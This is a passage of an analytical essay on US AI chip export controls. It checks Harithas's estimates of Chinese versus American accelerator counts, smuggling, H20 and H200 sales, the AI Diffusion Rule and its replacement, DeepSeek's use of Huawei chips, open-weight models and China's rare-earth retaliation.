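6. GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train, but a single model could need millions by 2030. A patchwork of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would no longer be enough.

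On this view, a leaky embargo can still succeed, because its purpose is to make competing so difficult that improvised methods fail.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Many of the chips belong to competing companies, such as Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. They also come in several types that run at different speeds, and Huawei's need different software from Nvidia's. In ordinary training the chips repeatedly stop to combine their results, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. One laboratory could therefore do much less with four million assorted accelerators than with four million identical ones.

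Harithas's evidence for pooling is the National Unified Computing Power Network, a programme launched in 2022 to share computing power across China, like an electrical grid. But a network that lets users borrow spare capacity is not the same as a training cluster. Harithas cites reports that China already trains models across several data centres, and says doing this properly would require breakthroughs in asynchronous training, where chips keep working without waiting for each other.

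He presents pooling as one part of a strategy that a Chinese planner might adopt. Another is to put fewer people in charge. In 2023 Beijing slimmed down its science ministry and placed it under a new Communist Party commission, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also oversees semiconductor funding. The planner would also hide strengths and weaknesses. A large cluster could sit near an aluminium smelter or a hydroelectric dam, where its power use would not stand out, while officials publicised modest targets.

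Harithas doesn't apply this to his own test. If China can hide its largest cluster, the laboratory could finish training its model before Washington knew the controls had failed.

Harithas's long-run conclusion depends on a forecast he doesn't give. Going from 25,000 chips in 2023 to a million in 2030 means growth of about 70 percent a year. China runs short only if the number of chips it can concentrate grows more slowly than that, and his count stops at the end of 2025. More efficient training methods, which he expects China to pursue, would delay the shortage.

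### Checking the count

Harithas builds his totals from shipment data and projections by SemiAnalysis:

| Group | Accelerators by end of 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|
| US laboratories and large cloud companies | 13.26 |
| Other US data centres and cloud providers | 1.05 |
| **US total** | **14.31** |
| China: Nvidia A800 and H800 | 0.79 |
| China: Nvidia H20 and B20 | 1.90 |
| China: Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.90 |
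| **China total** | **4.59** |

The paper gives China's total as 4.6 million accelerators in the text and 4.8 million above the itemised list. The items add up to 4.59 million, so 4.6 million is right. The wrong total seems to have affected the headline claim that the United States would have 9.5 million more accelerators than China, "14.3 million vs. 4.6 million". The difference between those numbers is 9.7 million, and it would be 9.5 million only if China had 4.8 million. The error is small and leaves the ratio at about three to one.

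His other comparison is less reliable. He calculates that five American AI companies would hold 2.21 million H100s by the end of 2024. At 4 petaflops each (4,000 trillion operations a second), those chips would total 8,840 exaflops. China's target for its national network was just over 300 exaflops by 2025, which he puts at about a thirtieth of the American total.

The multiplication is correct, but he doesn't give the numerical precision of either figure. Chips typically do about twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long. If the American total is for 8-bit numbers and the Chinese target is for 16-bit numbers, the gap is nearer 15 to 1.

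The thirtyfold ratio is also a poor measure of the real gap because the target of 300 exaflops equals only 75,000 H100s, at 4 petaflops each. Harithas says in the same paper that China can probably already build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, so either the target covers a small part of China's compute or the two figures use different scales. He also suggests that the target may be a feint, which is another good reason not to measure the gap by it.

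### What the count leaves out

A count of chips gives an H20 the same weight as Nvidia's best processor. Harithas notes that American chips are better, so the gap in compute must be larger than three to one, but he doesn't work out how much larger. The usual way to do so is to convert each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit calculations by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

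Harithas projected 1.9 million H20s and B20s for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China imported before Washington halted sales in April 2025 had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The difference is mostly because the H20 is slower than the H100, and partly because of the halt.

Harithas left out smuggled chips because they were hard to quantify. Epoch AI has since estimated them in two ways. One adds up alleged diversions, adjusts for false allegations and undetected schemes, and gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

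The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its total is close to earlier estimates by ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method.

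The raw evidence is also patchy. CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but considered the data "likely unreliable". Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

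Smuggling adds much more to China's compute than to its chip count. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, which would add only 10 percent to Harithas's count. But many are Nvidia's newest models, so they make up roughly a third of China's compute. Epoch AI also estimates that they make up 3 percent of the world's compute, which implies that China has about 9 percent. In Harithas's count, China has almost a quarter of the two countries' combined chips.

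The smuggled total is comparable to xAI's total at the end of 2025. This supports Harithas's claim that China could equip one competitive laboratory, though many of the known orders were for a few hundred or a few thousand chips, and nobody has shown that one laboratory holds most of them. The total is hard to reconcile with his advice from October 2024, because if smuggled chips could supply a frontier laboratory, enforcing the chip controls would do more than raise China's costs.

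Harithas also leaves out compute abroad, which he treats as beyond the scope of his paper. Chinese companies could generally rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres legally. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is equivalent to about 2,400 A100s, far fewer than in a frontier cluster. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

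The remote-access rule is easy to justify on the compute test but hard on the indigenization test, because a Chinese company that loses its rented Nvidia chips has more reason to buy from Huawei.

Another objection is that a laboratory needs chips not only for training but also for experiments and for serving its users. A model needs more chips as more people use it. A government that gave one laboratory enough chips to match an American training run would be taking them from companies that need them to run products. National totals therefore matter more than Harithas allows. A count in H100-equivalents doesn't show how large the shortage would be, because it leaves out memory speed, which often limits a chip when it runs a model.

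### H20 and H200 sales

Policy on chip sales changed several times after Harithas wrote. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. A *Financial Times* investigation cited by Epoch AI found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those three months, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. Legal H20 imports had been adding compute at roughly the same rate, so smuggling may have made up for much of what the ban cut off, although some of the smuggling would have happened anyway.

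When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing restricted imports, and something similar happened with the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and that Washington began considering applications case by case in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

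Few chips arrived at first. In July the head of BIS told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China let in a limited number in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them, but it gave no reason for stopping.

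The Express Tribune also says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would cover only 60,000 chips at $40,000 each, the price Harithas uses for an H100. Perhaps most of the stock was still unsold, or the estimate is too high.

Even a much smaller stockpile would be a problem for the compute test. Harithas's planner collects every chip available, but the real planners rejected some of the best on offer. Beijing seems to care more about protecting its own chipmakers than about maximising compute on the mainland. It may also think that its companies can get enough from smugglers and foreign data centres, which would fit its order to keep most of the H200s abroad.

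### Faster substitution and lost sales

Critics say the controls give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy at home, and their money pays for the next generation of Chinese chips. Meanwhile, American companies lose revenue they could have spent on research. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest, but the lost revenue is real. China had bought almost $18 billion of H20 chips before the April 2025 halt. By August 2026, Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

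Washington didn't cause all of that loss, since Beijing limited imports even when American policy allowed them. But the controls probably contributed to Beijing's decision, because a government has good reason to want its own products after seeing a supplier's become illegal, legal and illegal again.

Lost sales also do not necessarily speed up substitution. Huawei can take over Nvidia's customers only if it can make enough chips, and shortages of memory and of capacity at SMIC keep its output far below Nvidia's. More orders would not raise that output quickly while China lacks the machines to expand production. This supports Harithas's preference for equipment controls, because a chip ban raises demand for Chinese chips and equipment controls stop Chinese factories from meeting it.

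The critics have a better case on software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Programmers who have to use Ascend chips will find and fix many of those faults, and controls on lithography machines don't slow that work.

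## The AI Diffusion Rule, DeepSeek and Chinese retaliation

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. The existing chip controls covered China and a few dozen other countries, so Chinese companies could buy or rent chips through countries the controls didn't cover. The new rule would have extended licensing to the whole world and limited the number of chips most countries could import.

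In his February 2025 CSIS paper, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas argued that the rule would slow diversion to China but also push friendly countries towards technology that Washington doesn't control. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows what it would have done. Some of his assumptions can still be checked against later events, particularly those about Malaysia, the Trump administration and Chinese AI models.

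### The three tiers

Tier 1 was 18 allies and chipmaking countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, that could buy without limit. Tier 3 covered China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, and BIS would refuse licences for exports to them by default. Everyone else was in Tier 2, which put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states were there too, which Harithas takes as a sign that loyalty wasn't enough to get into Tier 1. He thinks Washington also wanted governments that would police re-exports as strictly as it does.

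Chips could reach a Tier 2 country by several routes:

- The country as a whole could import 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, first come, first served.
- A small buyer could order up to 1,699 without a licence, and these didn't count towards the country's cap.
- A local company that met strict security standards and cut its supply links with China could apply for a higher limit. This rose from about 100,000 at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027.
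- A Tier 1 company could get a single approval to build throughout Tier 2. If it was American, it had to keep at least half of its computing power at home and could put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country.

The United States can't inspect every data centre in the world. According to Harithas, the caps would have left fewer spare chips for smugglers to find, and the approvals would have steered the rest to companies that BIS could audit. He also expected data centre owners to lease their empty space to American cloud companies that already had approval, because the owners had loans to repay and couldn't wait for four federal departments to consider an application. Customers who then built their software on American services would find it expensive to move to Huawei.

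### What the cap was worth

BIS set the country cap at a TPP of 790 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, which gives the figure of 49,901. Newer chips score higher, so the same total buys fewer of them:

| Chip | Country cap | Top company limit, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 49,901 | 319,874 |
| B200 | 21,987 | 140,666 |
| GB300 | 13,192 | 84,400 |
| Typical chip of 2027 | 6,373 | 40,773 |

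For the last row, Harithas assumes performance doubles every 1.9 years, a rate he takes from Epoch AI. Two more years of progress multiply performance by about 2.07, and 13,192 divided by 2.07 is 6,373.

His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support his conclusion that the caps would increasingly limit "the compute available to T2 nations in practice". The cap fixes total performance, and by that measure 6,373 chips from 2027 match 49,901 H100s, so the country could train the same models and serve as many users as before.

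A Tier 2 country's cap would shrink relative to a frontier cluster as chips improve. If a leading American laboratory always had 100,000 of the newest chips, the cap would equal half of that cluster in H100s, 13 percent in GB300s and 6 percent in 2027 chips. This decline is enough to support Harithas's political argument that Tier 2 governments would resent Washington for deliberately keeping them behind.

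A country could lose compute in one way, by filling its cap with GB300s. TPP gives full credit for 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them, and most of the GB300's advantage is in 4-bit. In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is hardly faster than the B200, so the country would have about 40 percent less 8-bit computing power than if it had chosen B200s.

Two of Harithas's comparisons are also inaccurate. He describes the cap as more than double the compute used to train GPT-4, but that compares only the number of chips. GPT-4's 25,000 A100s scored 4,992 each, so the cap allowed about six times as much compute. He calls 100,000 H100s three times the capacity of xAI's Memphis cluster in 2024, but that cluster had about 100,000. The company limit for 2027 would have been three times the size of the cluster.

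Harithas claims that Tier 2 countries would probably lack the compute to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for a frontier model and about ten times the level of GPT-4. But the cap would have allowed a country enough chips to do it. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 49,901 H100s would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The country would have to put its whole allocation into one cluster, which is unlikely if companies claim the chips first come, first served.

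### Malaysia and the "Third Way"

Harithas expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and nearly half of that was for Nvidia's most advanced chips. These chips need liquid cooling and up to 130 kilowatts per rack. An owner who couldn't get the advanced chips could install older ones, but then the expensive cooling and power equipment would go to waste.

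Malaysia was also an obvious target for the rule, because much of the demand there was Chinese. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, or about 18 percent of the projected total. Harithas thought some of the displaced business would go to Australia, a Tier 1 country with about 3,000 megawatts planned. Some Tier 2 countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them buy some without one.

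He worried more about how Tier 2 governments would respond over the years. He thought they could avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing by taking a "Third Way", in which they pool their chips and then develop modest ones of their own. These might be specialised chips for industry, or accelerators based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a licence. He compared the effect to that of the US sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, which he said pushed China into its campaign for self-sufficiency in 2019.

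By his account, the rule would hold only under three conditions:

1. Complying with it costs less than switching to another supplier.
2. Other chips and software remain too inefficient to serve even as a mid-range alternative.
3. China's own AI technology develops more slowly than Washington expects.

The second condition seems likely to hold for some time. A free instruction set such as RISC-V removes a licensing problem, but someone still has to manufacture the chip, and the leading factories depend on American equipment. China has spent far more on chipmaking than any Tier 2 country could, and its accelerators are still years behind. Harithas admits that RISC-V is not a ready solution. A more realistic danger for Washington was that Tier 2 countries would adopt Chinese technology, and whether they would depends on the third condition.

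He made three recommendations:

- Washington should create a "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce the controls better. They would get higher caps and quicker approvals, perhaps with a yearly revision of the thresholds.
- It should compete with China in open-weight models, for instance by giving vetted foreign researchers supervised access to computers at American universities and by certifying trustworthy models.
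- BIS should track where chips are in real time and build automatic warnings of diversion.

The tracking proposal goes further than the waybills he suggested in 2024, which would have followed a chip only until delivery. It would also have helped BIS apply the rule, because the agency can't enforce a national cap without knowing what each country has installed.

### What replaced the rule

Harithas thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule, because it fitted the policy of containing China and gave Washington something to bargain with. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and publish a replacement "in the future", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). At the same time, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls.

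The replacement took 18 months. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, describes a draft that would have required foreign companies to invest in the United States, which the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026. Meanwhile, the administration loosened the rules for China. Its January 2026 policy on the H200 requires independent testing in the United States before export, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains, and BIS still refuses applications by default if the chips would come from a third country.

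The Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed the Diffusion Rule from its regulations on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that limits Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), replaces the worldwide tiers with new licence requirements for only five countries. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restores the licence requirements that some countries had before the Diffusion Rule and drops the controls on model weights.

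Harithas was wrong about the rule but partly right about the policy. He had named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil among the countries that would suffer, and all four are on the new list, though India, which he ranked second after Malaysia, is not. The exemption for American-owned customers, which comes with reporting requirements, again gives data centres in the five listed countries a reason to prefer American tenants. The Diffusion Rule would have given similar privileges to companies from other Tier 1 countries, but the new exemption does not.

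The new rule has no equivalent of Tier 2A. Harithas wanted to reward countries for better enforcement, whereas BIS threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

Malaysia has responded by cooperating. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to follow the American rules, but said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by their tenants, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that his government is considering a law to monitor the chips that data centres use. Under such a law, Malaysian officials would do some of the tracking Harithas wanted. After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on November 24, Malaysia also instructed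 its investment agency to tell data centres not to serve them.

None of this looks like a Third Way, but Harithas had predicted that Tier 2 governments would comply in public and resent it in private, which makes his forecast hard to refute. A few weeks of official statements can't show whether he was right. That depends on what these governments build over the next several years.

The economic damage he feared is easier to see. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers could now struggle to get funding. An unnamed former project manager said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never materialise, but added that some of it was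 doubtful anyway because operators reserve more electricity than they may need. ByteDance may escape part of the effect, because the remote-access rule exempts the recommendation systems that social media companies use.

### DeepSeek and the value of scarce chips

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models, and anyone could download its weights (the trained parameters). DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

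Harithas agreed that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient, but he thought China still lacked the compute to deploy models widely and to let them reason at length. Reasoning models make the shortage worse because they use much more computation for each answer.

John Villasenor (2025), in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* for the Brookings Institution, argued that the controls had backfired by encouraging Chinese engineers to do more with less. Dario Amodei (2025), chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought the cost of a given level of AI was already falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's savings were roughly what one should expect. He expected companies to spend such savings on better models, which would make access to large numbers of chips even more important.

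The disagreement is partly about whether efficiency can replace chips. If American companies have ten times as many chips, a Chinese company can match them only with methods that are ten times as efficient and that the Americans don't have. DeepSeek publishes much of its work, so its competitors can use it on their larger clusters. This supports Amodei's view of the size of the gap. Villasenor could still be right that scarcity sped up Chinese research, but it's hard to know what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

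Evidence from late 2026 supports Harithas on deployment, because it shows that Huawei's Ascend chips are good enough to serve customers. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and is turning to Huawei. In September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. In December, it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

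Training models on Chinese chips is harder than running them. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs adjusted all the parameters of a DeepSeek V4 model. But post-training refines an already trained model and usually takes much less computing power than the original training. Even if each 910C performed as well in training as it does when running models, at 60 percent of an H100, the cluster would equal only about 600 H100s. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, describes Chinese chipmakers as still struggling with training.

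The real test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on the Ascend 950, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). Shan and Patel expect Huawei's technology to be DeepSeek's main platform by 2028 at the latest. They consider Huawei's software mature, whereas Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software as buggy and badly documented. Both assessments could be fair, since DeepSeek's engineers can fix problems that an ordinary customer could not.

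### Open-weight models

The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. Harithas thought this favoured China. A Tier 2 developer could avoid the controls by publishing its model, and Chinese companies were already the most active publishers.

But Harithas noted that most Tier 2 developers would have to rent the chips for such a large model, and they couldn't prove in advance that they would publish it. A cautious cloud company might refuse to rent to them. He therefore expected them to make smaller, more efficient models or build on Chinese ones.

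The exemption can't explain the success of Chinese open-weight models, because the rule never took effect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Harithas had recommended that the United States take the lead in open models, but it had not done so.

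The gap depends on the task. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the delay in cybersecurity was roughly twice Raschka's figure. That figure also leaves out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

Even a three-month gap doesn't refute Harithas's argument about compute. A company can have a model that does well on benchmarks without having enough chips to offer it to millions of people. It can also save compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers. But the small gap weakens the case for the Diffusion Rule's aim of keeping Tier 2 countries a generation behind. A company in Malaysia can download a nearly current model, and running one takes far fewer chips than training one.

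### Chinese retaliation

Harithas mentions retaliation only in passing, saying that Beijing had moved from restraint to countermeasures. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, China banned nearly all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users.

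In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals, including two that strengthen the magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this claim to the reach of American chip controls.

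Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that autumn. Beijing suspended its October controls for a year, and the White House suspended a new rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Chinese retaliation had therefore helped to win a concession on US export controls, a risk that Harithas's tests of those controls leave out.

Beijing has since extended the pause on the October measures to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also suspended the gallium, germanium and antimony ban in November 2025 and has extended that suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The April 2025 licences remain in force. The ban on exports to the American military does too, according to Global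 Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).
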